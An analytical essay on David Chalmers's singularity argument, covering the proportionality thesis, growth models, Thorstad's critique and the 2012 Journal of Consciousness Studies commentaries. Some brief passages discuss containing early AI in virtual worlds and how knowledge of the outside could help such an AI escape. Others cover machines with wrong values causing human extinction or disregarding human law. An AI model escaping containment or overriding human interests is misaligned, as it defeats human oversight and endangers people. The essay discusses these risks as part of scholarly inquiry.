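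The argument then has three premises:

1. *Equivalence*: before long, there will be AI.
2. *Extension*: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. *Amplification*: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Together they imply that superintelligence will exist before too long. Chalmers attaches the words "absent defeaters" to every premise and to the conclusion.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion also allows centuries. Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil had all given dates within a few decades of when they wrote. Chalmers thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

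Chalmers's three decades run until 2040. Ord reports in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that by 2026 AI systems were helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them, though he gives no figure for their share of the research. Chalmers had allowed that AI systems might start improving AI before they reached the human level, but he didn't find it obvious that they could, so this has begun earlier than he expected.

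Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. He divides defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters, and motivational ones, such as a decision not to proceed. A nuclear war that ended AI research would be a defeater, and the argument could still be correct, because people would have had the capacity and lost the chance to use it. But if no possible machine could be much more intelligent than a person, that would not count as a defeater, and the argument would be wrong. Without this restriction, Chalmers would be saying only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which nobody could dispute. He admits that the distinction is unclear for resource shortages, which might remove a capacity or only keep someone from using it.

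### Reaching and passing the human level

Chalmers's main argument for the first premise relies on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. The brain appears to be a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ do. People keep getting better at simulating biological machines, so they should eventually be able to emulate the brain. The emulation would behave much as a person does, so it would count as AI.

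Many of the objections philosophers had raised to AI over the previous decades don't affect Chalmers's argument. Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols, and Roger Penrose held that it uses quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Both allowed that the brain is some kind of mechanism, so people might build an artificial system that works the same way. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could behave exactly like a person and have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because machines that act superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The remaining objection is that something nonphysical, which nobody could reproduce, helps control the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism, the view that consciousness isn't physical, but sees little evidence for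 a version this strong.

His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce comparable intelligence much faster. An opponent can reply that evolution needed an enormously complicated history or a great deal of luck. After commentators pressed these points, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in 2012 and relied mainly on the emulation argument.

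For the second premise, Chalmers introduces the extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, then AI+ follows almost by definition, so the question is whether the method will be extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproduction doesn't create greater intelligence. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. This fits a report in Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) that Chalmers rejected emulation as the path to superintelligence in his talk and favoured evolving AI in a simulation. In the 2010 article he adds that emulated brains could still help, for instance by running on fast hardware and searching for an extendible method. He expects programming, machine learning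 and artificial evolution to be extendible, since almost every program ever written has had room for improvement.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because a new version of a program is often faster or cheaper to run without being more intelligent, and Chalmers has already said that speed doesn't count. But he needs only a modest step, from the intelligence of an average person to slightly beyond that of the cleverest one. Rejecting that step means believing that every method stops working somewhere in that narrow range, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

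### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports the third premise by mathematical induction. He calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, which may be human, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ. The induction starts with AI₁ and holds that each system AIₙ will, absent defeaters, create a system AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ. Enough such steps lead to AI++.

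Each system, by definition, uses whatever capacity it has unless a defeater intervenes. A definition cannot guarantee that AIₙ has the capacity to create something better than itself by δ, so Chalmers relies on the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose that people, at level 1, can design a system at level 1.1 and nothing better. That system is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are, so by the thesis the best system it can design is at least 10 per cent better than the best they can design, at level 1.21. The next reaches 1.331, and after *n* generations the level is 1.1ⁿ. A hundredfold increase takes

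*n* = ln 100 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.3,

so the forty-ninth generation passes it.

Now suppose that the gains halve. Chalmers considers this possibility himself: a 10 per cent increase leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The level approaches

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

Each machine in this endless sequence is more intelligent than its creator, but none is even a quarter more intelligent than a person. Both sequences have the same first generation, so nobody could tell from the success of one self-improving system which sequence had begun.

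Some intermediate cases show how much depends on how quickly the gains shrink. The levels and generation counts below come from compounding the gains, starting with people at level 1 and a first gain of 10 per cent.

| Later gains | Level the sequence approaches | Generations to reach level 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 10 per cent | No limit | 49 |
| Each 2 per cent smaller than the one before | About 130 | 144 |
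| Each 5 per cent smaller than the one before | About 7 | Never |
| Each half the one before | About 1.21 | Never |
| 10 per cent divided by 2, then by 3, then by 4 and so on | No limit | About 6 × 10¹⁹ |

In the second row, the third gain is 9.6 per cent instead of 10, a difference that researchers might not notice. In the last row there is no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase takes so many generations that it would never happen in practice. Good's observation that a better designer can design a better machine is true in every row, but the cases that lead to superintelligence are the ones where the proportionality thesis, or something close to it, also holds.

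Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, as long as people can create the first system of that type and those systems can create more. It also needs to hold only for the number of generations it takes to reach superintelligence, and he gives 100 as an example. This makes the thesis easier to defend, although somebody still has to show that such a type of system exists.

The thesis also doesn't specify a timescale. If each generation takes a year, 49 generations take 49 years, which just about fits "within decades". If each takes a month, they take about four years. Chalmers separately assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Ord calls the time for one pass through the loop the generation time, and shows that if it can't fall below some minimum, intelligence can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains are. Chalmers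 can accept this because he uses "singularity" to mean the explosion, not a point where a quantity becomes infinite.

A harder problem is what the percentages measure. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. As Ord explains, a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths on that measure gives the odds that one will beat the other. The same progress in chess programs can therefore appear as a steady gain in rating points or as exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers answers that the scale has to match people's intuitions about intelligence well enough for AI++ to deserve the name. That is reasonable, but intuition is a poor guide to whether a machine far beyond any human is 10 per cent or 5 per cent better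 than its predecessor, and the table shows how much that difference matters.

### An explosion without "intelligence"

Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing, so Chalmers restates the argument using two capacities, G and H, instead of intelligence. G, which might be programming ability, is self-amplifying, meaning that increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. H, which might be some kind of reasoning ability, is a capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. If people can create systems with more G than they have, then both G and H will explode unless something prevents it.

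In the formal version, G′(x) is the highest level of G in any system that x can create. People can start the process if their G′ exceeds their G. Chalmers then requires that, in every system people create directly or through other systems, raising G by some factor raises G′ by at least the same factor. If the first new system has δ times as much G as its human creators (δ is now a ratio), the *n*th can have at least δⁿ times as much. When δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase in G again takes 49 generations (log₁.₁ 100, rounded up). The link between G and H can be much looser. If people needed a thousandfold increase in G to get the H they care about, the number of generations would rise only to 73.

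Desirable capacities need not all increase with G. Chalmers thinks the ability to do science is more likely than happiness to do so. He adds that a better designer needn't be happier to create happier systems, so an explosion in G might still bring more happiness if the designers wanted it to. But by the same reasoning, it might also bring a greater ability to build weapons, another capacity on his list, if the designers wanted that.

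This version of the argument answers objections to the word "intelligence", but it still relies on the proportionality thesis, which is now part of the definition of G. It does make the thesis easier to investigate. Nobody knows how to measure intelligence in general across people and machines, but researchers can at least test whether programs that are better at programming write programs that are better still.

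### What could prevent an explosion

The restatement also lets Chalmers classify objections into three kinds. A structural obstacle is that there may be no suitable G. A correlation obstacle is that G may explode without increasing any capacity people care about. A manifestation obstacle is that defeaters may keep those capacities from ever being used.

The structural obstacles include an upper limit on intelligence and the possibility that humans are just below the level needed to create something better than themselves. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach either point. He takes diminishing returns more seriously. His main reply is that a 10 per cent increase in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a larger increase in the next generation. As evidence he cites Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would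 have designed nothing of importance, even though Chalmers regards the difference in their abilities as relatively small.

Another structural worry is that small improvements might lead to a design that no further small change can improve. Chalmers replies that the space of possible minds contains a vast number of paths, so a dead end in every direction is unlikely, and that designers can also jump to a distant, better design if they can see one. This is a good answer to the claim that progress must stop at a local peak. But it doesn't establish how much better the next design would be or how long designers would need to find it, so it gives little support to the claim that gains would be proportionate.

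Chalmers says less about correlation, or how closely different abilities go together. He considers the question open, but suspects that enough abilities are correlated to make an intelligence explosion interesting. A system's ability to design other systems with a given capacity would be enough, even if the designer lacked that capacity itself.

In 2010 Chalmers rated the manifestation obstacles as the most serious and the motivational ones as the most likely. People might decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems might conclude that creating successors was against their own interests. A single AI+ strongly motivated to create greater ones could be enough to overcome this if it came first, but if others already existed, they might hold it back. Chalmers also discussed a government ban with cadets and staff at West Point, who agreed that the United States wouldn't impose one because it would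 only make a foreign power more likely to develop the technology first. This discussion led him to mention the prospect of an AI arms race, which Vinge had also expected.

By 2012 Chalmers had changed his emphasis. He wrote in his reply that the success of his arguments, and the prospects for a full singularity, might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. He reported a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, people train a "superteacher" who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Because training teachers is itself a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would expect this to happen. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per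 cent better at teaching, and that the brain's capacity would eventually limit the gains. AI designers may escape the second problem, because they can change the mind they are building, but the first still applies to them. The parody shows that an ability to produce more of itself isn't enough for an explosion.

### Whether intelligence constrains values

Chalmers's argument leaves open whether superintelligence would be good for people. He says that if a powerful AI+ or AI++ has the wrong values, people should expect disaster by their own standards. The values needn't be malicious. If a system valued scientific progress and was indifferent to human existence, he wouldn't expect humans to survive in the long run.

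Chalmers's first preference is for AI based on humans, either enhanced brains or emulations, because it would start with roughly human values, whose flaws people understand. For other AI, he considers two ways of instilling values. One is to make a system value fulfilling human wishes, but it might do so by changing the wishes. The other is to make it directly value the things people value, but it might then compete with people for them. He regards Yudkowsky's provably friendly AI as an ideal to aim for, but thinks it optimistic to expect the first AI to be built that way. As a simpler precaution, he suggests making early systems strongly averse to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. He also recommends keeping early systems in virtual worlds, although he doubts that this could contain a superintelligence.

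So far Chalmers has assumed that a system's intelligence doesn't affect its values. He associates this with David Hume's view that a system can have any values, however intelligent and rational it is. On Immanuel Kant's view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, then an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion". People would have less control over the values of later systems, since those systems might reject their predecessors' values as irrational, but the new values might be better.

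Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He points out that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality with morality already built in, which a machine could lack however intelligent it was. Earlier in the article, Chalmers also allows that replacing humans with more intelligent beings might be objectively good, though bad for the humans. So even if intelligence did lead to morality, a perfectly moral machine wouldn't necessarily protect people. Bostrom later made the Humean view one of his two main theses.

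In the last part of the article, Chalmers considers the place of people in a world with superintelligence. He sees four possibilities: extinction, isolation from the machines, life as their inferiors, or integration with them. He prefers integration, which he thinks would eventually mean replacing the biological brain altogether, perhaps by uploading the mind to a computer. Uploading brings him back to his own specialism, since it matters a great deal whether the uploaded mind would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

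### Thorstad's critique of the growth assumptions

The most detailed attack on the proportionality thesis came 14 years later, in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He denies that there is good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond that of people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He points out that rapid growth often stops. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would become infinite in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

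Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and companies kept up the pace only by adding far more people and money. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

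Bottlenecks could also slow growth. If engineers can't speed up one-tenth of an algorithm, the whole becomes at most ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. Energy, money and the size of atoms also limit hardware improvements. Finally, Thorstad argues that large increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

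Thorstad finds that Chalmers supports the thesis with a single observation, the comparison between Turing and an average person. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that proportionate gains would last through many generations. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. And if the example is about design ability instead, it isn't clear that Turing's machines had any, or that his advantage over an average person was small. These criticisms are convincing, because one case in which a difference between designers mattered a great deal doesn't show that the same would happen dozens of times in a row, as the thesis requires.

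Thorstad's broader case is less decisive against Chalmers, partly because it argues against faster growth than Chalmers needs. Thorstad notes that exponential growth can be too slow for an explosion, since intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold. But twenty years is well within Chalmers's "decades". Chalmers could also count some of the physical constraints as defeaters, in which case they would make his conclusion less interesting without contradicting it.

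The claim about ideas has a more specific answer, which Thorstad partly anticipates when he notes that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns. Ord describes one from work by Tom Davidson and colleagues. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, *L* the amount of research labour and *k* a constant. Then

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^λ / *A*^β,

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down as *A* rises. But if AIs do the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling their efficiency doubles the labour they can supply. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 16 per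 cent less time than the one before. If β is 1, each takes 19 per cent longer. So the fact that ideas become harder to find doesn't settle the matter, because the supply of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty.

Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in efficiency, and hence in the amount of labour, but not in intelligence. By Chalmers's definitions, a growing number of equally able AIs isn't AI++, though he did say that a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes returns to capability as well as to efficiency, which gives a different threshold: growth accelerates if a combined measure of the returns is above 1, settles at a steady rate if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is below 1. This condition has much the same role as the proportionality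 thesis, but it explicitly accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, and researchers can try to estimate its parts.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to dismiss. To test most new ideas for AI, AIs need computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the sceptics' view that research labour and computing power are complements, so more of one helps little without more of the other. In that case, a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for the same chips. The efficiency model above leaves this out, since it lets research labour grow without requiring more experiments.

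Thorstad's comparison of computing power with performance also depends on the choice of scale. The linear gains in chess are gains in Elo points, and because Elo is logarithmic, a steady rise in points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity to supply measures that show exponential improvement, and the odds of winning are one such measure. But the chess results don't show whether intelligence grew exponentially or slowly, since nothing makes the odds of winning a better measure of intelligence than the rating.

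Past growth can't resolve the dispute on its own. Ord shows that once a model goes beyond a simple power law, nobody can tell from the returns over a finite period whether growth will eventually become infinite. This counts against both Chalmers's use of Turing and Thorstad's use of semiconductors. Chalmers, however, needs proportionate gains only until machines reach superintelligence, and gains that shrink slowly would be enough. In the case where each gain is 2 per cent smaller than the last, returns diminish from the start, as Thorstad expects, but the machines still become more than a hundred times as intelligent as people before they level off.

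## The 26 commentaries of 2012 and Chalmers's reply

In 2012, twelve years before Thorstad criticized Chalmers's growth assumptions, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed 26 commentaries by philosophers, scientists and writers on Chalmers's article. Chalmers replied in the same volume. One pair of commentators persuaded him to change his case, but hardly anyone examined the proportionality thesis.

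### How the symposium came about

Chalmers gave a plenary talk on the singularity at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona. Awret recalls that the two discussed it at one of the conference's "end of consciousness" parties and agreed it would suit a special issue. They wanted responses from philosophers, AI researchers, biologists, futurists and science fiction writers. Awret became guest editor, and the invited and submitted pieces filled two issues of volume 19, numbers 1–2 and 7–8.

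The line-up was still changing when the first issue came out. Awret's introduction places an article by Shulman and Bostrom in that issue, but a LessWrong post, *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, lists it among the articles still to come. Two of the final 26 articles, by the philosophers Selmer Bringsjord and Eric Steinhart, are not on Awret's list. The commentaries ranged from three to 44 pages. Chalmers's reply was 27 pages long, about one page per article.

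Two of the articles had joint authors, so there were 28 contributors. Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. The other eleven were two writers, Shulman from the Singularity Institute, and one person each from cultural studies, cybernetics, economics, mathematics, neuroscience, physics, psychiatry and psychology. He also roughly tallied the articles by their attitude to the singularity, and the table combines the two counts.

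| Attitude, as Chalmers judged it | Articles | Philosophers | AI researchers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholeheartedly in favour | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Sympathetic | 11 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Wholly sceptical | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Not classified | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Chalmers's four categories add up to only 25 articles. He left out the one by the philosopher Richard Brown, which is about consciousness.

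Six of the eight AI researchers were at least sympathetic, but this is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The editor chose many of the contributors, and people who think a subject is worthless seldom write about it.

The symposium also dealt less with catastrophe than its place in this literature might suggest. About twelve of the articles deal mainly with whether AI or a singularity will happen, and only three with how people should handle a singularity. The rest discuss what a singularity would be like, consciousness, personal identity, and connections with science fiction and theology.

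Chalmers wrote that his numbered premises only partly succeeded in pinning the sceptics down. Of the seven wholehearted sceptics, only Bringsjord, McDermott and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky engaged with the arguments in detail.

### Could evolution have been lucky?

Shulman and Bostrom, who were broadly on Chalmers's side, wrote the commentary that had the most effect on him. Chalmers had argued that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that this argument may be flawed because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, so everyone who asks lives on a planet where it did.

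Suppose there are a trillion suitable planets. If intelligence evolves easily, it might appear on one planet in a thousand, which makes a billion intelligent species. If it is hard to evolve, it might appear on one in a billion, which makes a thousand. In either case, every intelligent species would find that evolution had produced intelligence on its planet. So the fact that we evolved seems to be no evidence for either hypothesis, and if our evolution took extraordinary luck, engineers who imitate evolution may fail.

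Shulman and Bostrom's reply to this worry uses the *self-indication assumption*, a rule for reasoning about one's own existence. It favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. If the easy and hard hypotheses start out equally probable, the odds in favour of the easy one become

10⁹ / 10³ = 1,000,000 to 1.

The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, on which Shulman and Bostrom also drew. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If tails, they wake her twice, and erase her memory of the first time before the second. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Some philosophers say one half, because she knew all along that she would wake. Others say one third, because on average one in three awakenings follows heads. The self-indication assumption leads to the second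 answer. It is controversial because it also favours any theory on which the universe contains more observers, even without other evidence for that theory.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered animals that evolved some intelligence separately from humans, such as octopuses. Humans could exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so if human intelligence were a lucky accident, we would have no particular reason to expect clever octopuses. This evidence therefore avoids most of the selection effect. But it covers only the steps octopuses took after their line split from ours, so it can't show that the earlier steps or the final step to human-level intelligence were easy.

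According to Awret, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that human-level intelligence is not exceedingly improbable on a planet like Earth. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption and agreed that the octopus evidence carries some weight, but he decided to rest his first premise mainly on brain emulation. He was right to stop relying on his evolutionary argument, because Shulman and Bostrom's repair of it depends on a disputed principle of probability.

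### What a copied brain might leave out

Plotnitsky doubted that emulation would work, because the brain might be too complex to copy soon. Chalmers replied that people would probably be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well by 2100. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" are not science, but they are generous, and Plotnitsky needed a reason to think that the brain would still be too complex to copy after 300 years. Plotnitsky also suggested that an exact copy of a person might require repeating the history of the universe. But an emulation only needs to behave as the person might have behaved, allowing for the ordinary fluctuations of a brain.

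The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield offered "reality checks" on Chalmers's philosophy. She stressed that neurons aren't fixed components, because they keep adapting to new situations. Replacing them one at a time with artificial parts might therefore make sense logically but be meaningless in practice. Chalmers replied that a simulation could include the chemistry that makes neurons adapt, which would take more detail but not a different kind of method. This is a good answer if emulation is centuries away, but Greenfield's objection is much more serious for anyone expecting it within a few decades.

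Greenfield also thought that AI would lack understanding. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made a similar point about the body and its environment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn made one about culture. All three doubted that intelligence is only information processing. Chalmers replied that he had never said it was. Anyone who prefers to define intelligence as understanding can use that word in his argument instead. Engineers can also give an AI a robot body, a rich environment and other intelligent systems to interact with.

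Chalmers has the stronger argument about human-level AI, but his reply is less complete for the later steps. If a system has to learn by acting in the world, its successors may need time to do the same, and faster hardware won't shorten an experiment or a childhood among people. Heylighen's view also matters for safety, because he thought an AI confined to a virtual world would be much less capable. Engineers could make the virtual world more like the real one, but the AI would then learn more about the people outside, and that knowledge could help it escape.

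Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, thought that designing something more intelligent than a person would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thinking. Chalmers answered that emulation could copy a system without anyone understanding it, and that machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence by quite different routes. Later events support Chalmers on this point, since engineers have trained neural networks to do a great deal of intellectual work without a complete theory of human thought.

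### Shrinking gains and uncomputable problems

In *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers*, McDermott (2012), an AI researcher at Yale, allowed that machines might become somewhat more intelligent than people but saw little reason to expect superintelligence. His first objection was that if each gain in intelligence is smaller than the last by a constant factor, the total approaches a limit, as in Chalmers's own example of gains that halve.

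Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition. In the 2010 argument, each system exceeds its predecessor by at least a fixed amount, so the gains can't shrink in this way. Chalmers is right about the text, but McDermott's objection, put more carefully, challenges the proportionality thesis.

McDermott also argued that no method for building AI can be extended without limit. According to Awret, McDermott thought hardware breakthroughs were too discontinuous and unpredictable to count on a smooth series of them. Chalmers answered that he needed extendible methods only for the small step from human-level AI to something slightly better. After that, he expected the machines to invent new methods.

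McDermott (2012) went further in a separate report, *Theorem (informal statement)*, which he said he had no room for in his commentary. He argued that Chalmers's extendible methods can't exist unless P = NP. That would mean that whenever a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem, there is also a quick way to find one, which most computer scientists don't believe. The theorem depends on a very demanding definition of an extendible method. At each step, the method must yield a program that can quickly solve every problem up to a certain size in one of the hardest classes of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. People can design computers without being able to solve all such problems quickly themselves. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute replied that an intelligence explosion requires only machines that vastly outperform people, and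 McDermott told Muehlhauser that he agreed.

Chalmers had a fallback argument in case human brains are already close to the limit of intelligence. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He wrote that the gap between such a being and people might be smaller than the gap between people and mice, but would be at least as large as the gap between people and dogs. Its speed would matter a great deal even if it were no more intelligent than the scientists. The example is less persuasive about what the being could accomplish, since the project also had to build reactors and factories, and fast thinking alone could not have produced the plutonium in a second.

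Marcus Hutter, a supporter of the singularity, asked how anyone could tell greater speed from greater intelligence. If everything in a virtual society sped up together, its inhabitants would notice no change, except that the world outside would seem to slow almost to a stop. Outsiders might also miss an intelligence explosion, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Chalmers thought both insiders and outsiders would have clues, such as effects on the outside world and processes that hadn't sped up. He suggested separating faster hardware from better algorithms and then choosing which to count as intelligence.

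Bringsjord claimed to have found a logical flaw in Chalmers's argument. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer program can solve certain problems, such as telling, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Bringsjord argued that ordinary programs can never create a system that solves such problems, so AI can never lead to superintelligence. He added that humans already exceed ordinary programs, in which case AI can't even reach the human level.

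Chalmers's argument is much stronger than Bringsjord's. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein might all be equivalent to ordinary programs in Bringsjord's sense, yet their intelligence differs enormously. So a program could be far more intelligent than Einstein without solving any uncomputable problem. The theorems also apply only to what a program can compute from its own resources and digital inputs. If nature contains processes that no program can reproduce, an AI could direct the assembly of a machine that uses them. If human brains rely on such processes, engineers might be able to use them too.

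### The premise nobody concentrated on

Chalmers was disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis or on what he called the structure of intelligence space. He meant how designs of different ability relate to one another, and which of them a designer could reach from where it starts. He had no conclusive argument of his own that superintelligence is possible.

Chalmers may have been a little hard on Aleksander. According to Awret, Aleksander argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design, which directly contradicts the thesis. Chalmers's reply addresses only his points about how far away AI is and how much self-knowledge it would require. Jürgen Schmidhuber also wrote about a mechanism for self-improvement, his "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change would be an improvement.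 Schmidhuber thought AI research was close to succeeding and that philosophers should catch up. Chalmers was cautious, because working versions lagged far behind the theory. Proving that each change is an improvement also doesn't establish how large the improvements will be or how long the machine must search for the next proof.

A member of the public, a teacher in Berkeley, came closer to the central issue than most of the contributors. The teacher parodied Good with a "superteacher" who could train still better teachers. Chalmers doubted that the gains would be proportionate and also questioned whether anyone could train the first superteacher. People know how to train ordinary teachers, but it isn't obvious that more of the same training would ever produce one who surpasses them all.

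That doubt corresponds to Chalmers's second premise, and his doubt about proportionate gains corresponds to the third. A defender of the singularity therefore has to find a difference between teaching and AI design for each premise. A plausible difference for the second is that AI designers are free to redesign the mind itself. No commentary offered evidence either way on the third.

### Would superintelligence come anyway?

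Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He first responded to the article in an April 2010 blog post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, and later wrote a 3,000-word comment for the journal. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he summed up his complaint by saying that Chalmers had added little to what people should already have known.

Hanson argued from long-run growth. The human population doubled roughly every 100,000 years among foragers and every 1,000 years among farmers, and the world economy has recently doubled about every fifteen years. Growth therefore sped up about a hundredfold with farming and nearly seventyfold with industry. Another speedup of that size would cut the doubling time to two or three months. Hanson also cited the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade in rich countries. He concluded that if these trends continue,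 civilization will become superintelligent within a few centuries, and that no special argument about self-improving machines is needed.

Chalmers replied that Hanson was ignoring time. Three IQ points per decade is 90 points in 300 years, which would make people much smarter but wouldn't put them as far above us as we are above mice. He said Hanson gave no argument that growth would speed up enormously. This is unfair, since the two earlier accelerations are Hanson's argument. But two cases are weak evidence for a third, and they measure population and economic output, not intelligence. A new era of growth would also need a cause, and if that cause were machines that design better machines, Hanson and Chalmers would be describing the same event.

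The philosopher Daniel Dennett briefly objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still be enormously important. This reply is enough to defend the importance of the conclusion, but it doesn't help with the third premise, which depends on the choice of measure.

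Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, drew on Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that if advanced civilizations run huge numbers of simulations containing people like us, most such people are simulated and we probably are too. Prinz inferred that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already and superintelligent beings created us. He expected them to destroy us before we could build a superintelligence that threatened them.

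Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once, leave them unobserved and collect the statistics at the end, so they would have little to fear from any one simulation. Neither philosopher has any evidence about what such creators would want, so neither clearly has the better argument. But Prinz's prediction, even if correct, does not refute Chalmers's conclusion, because destruction by the creators would count as a defeater. Chalmers said that he was happy with this limited conclusion, though it is very limited if it is compatible with the certainty that superintelligence will never exist.

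Two of the commentators thought people should spend their time on other problems. McDermott named environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and Dennett named our dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if others are more important. He argued that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. This is one of the most persuasive claims in the reply, because it holds even if his premises are only slightly plausible.

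### Contracts, nannies and uploads

Hanson also disagreed with Chalmers about how to deal with superintelligent machines. Chalmers wanted them to have the right values, whereas Hanson regarded them as humanity's descendants and saw the conflict as a familiar one between generations. Older generations want younger ones to treat them well and honour their customs, and have always had to live with some disappointment. In modern economies, older people partly deal with this by saving for retirement. Hanson therefore recommended strict enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, so that people could save for their later years and pay later generations to keep certain loyalties. He thought the machines would hesitate to break such contracts, because doing so might undermine the contract law they also relied on.

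Chalmers saw two problems with Hanson's approach, both due to the difference in power between people and machines. People might not have enough to offer the machines, and the machines might have little reason to respect human law. He gave the example of indigenous societies faced with invaders. The approach might work if the machines have values like ours, but somebody must first make sure that they do.

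A reader commenting on Hanson's post described how people could lose out even if nobody broke the law. A hundred trillion AIs might vote to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, because it corrodes metal and causes fires, and offer a lifetime subsidy to the ten billion people who still needed oxygen. Hyperinflation could then wipe out people's savings. Hanson acknowledged that taxation and inflation sometimes reduce retirement savings, and that the law already enforces few conditions on bequests. His proposal has the advantage of not requiring anyone to solve the problem of machine values in advance. But it protects people only as long as the machines need the same institutions that people do, and Chalmers is right that this depends on the machines' values.

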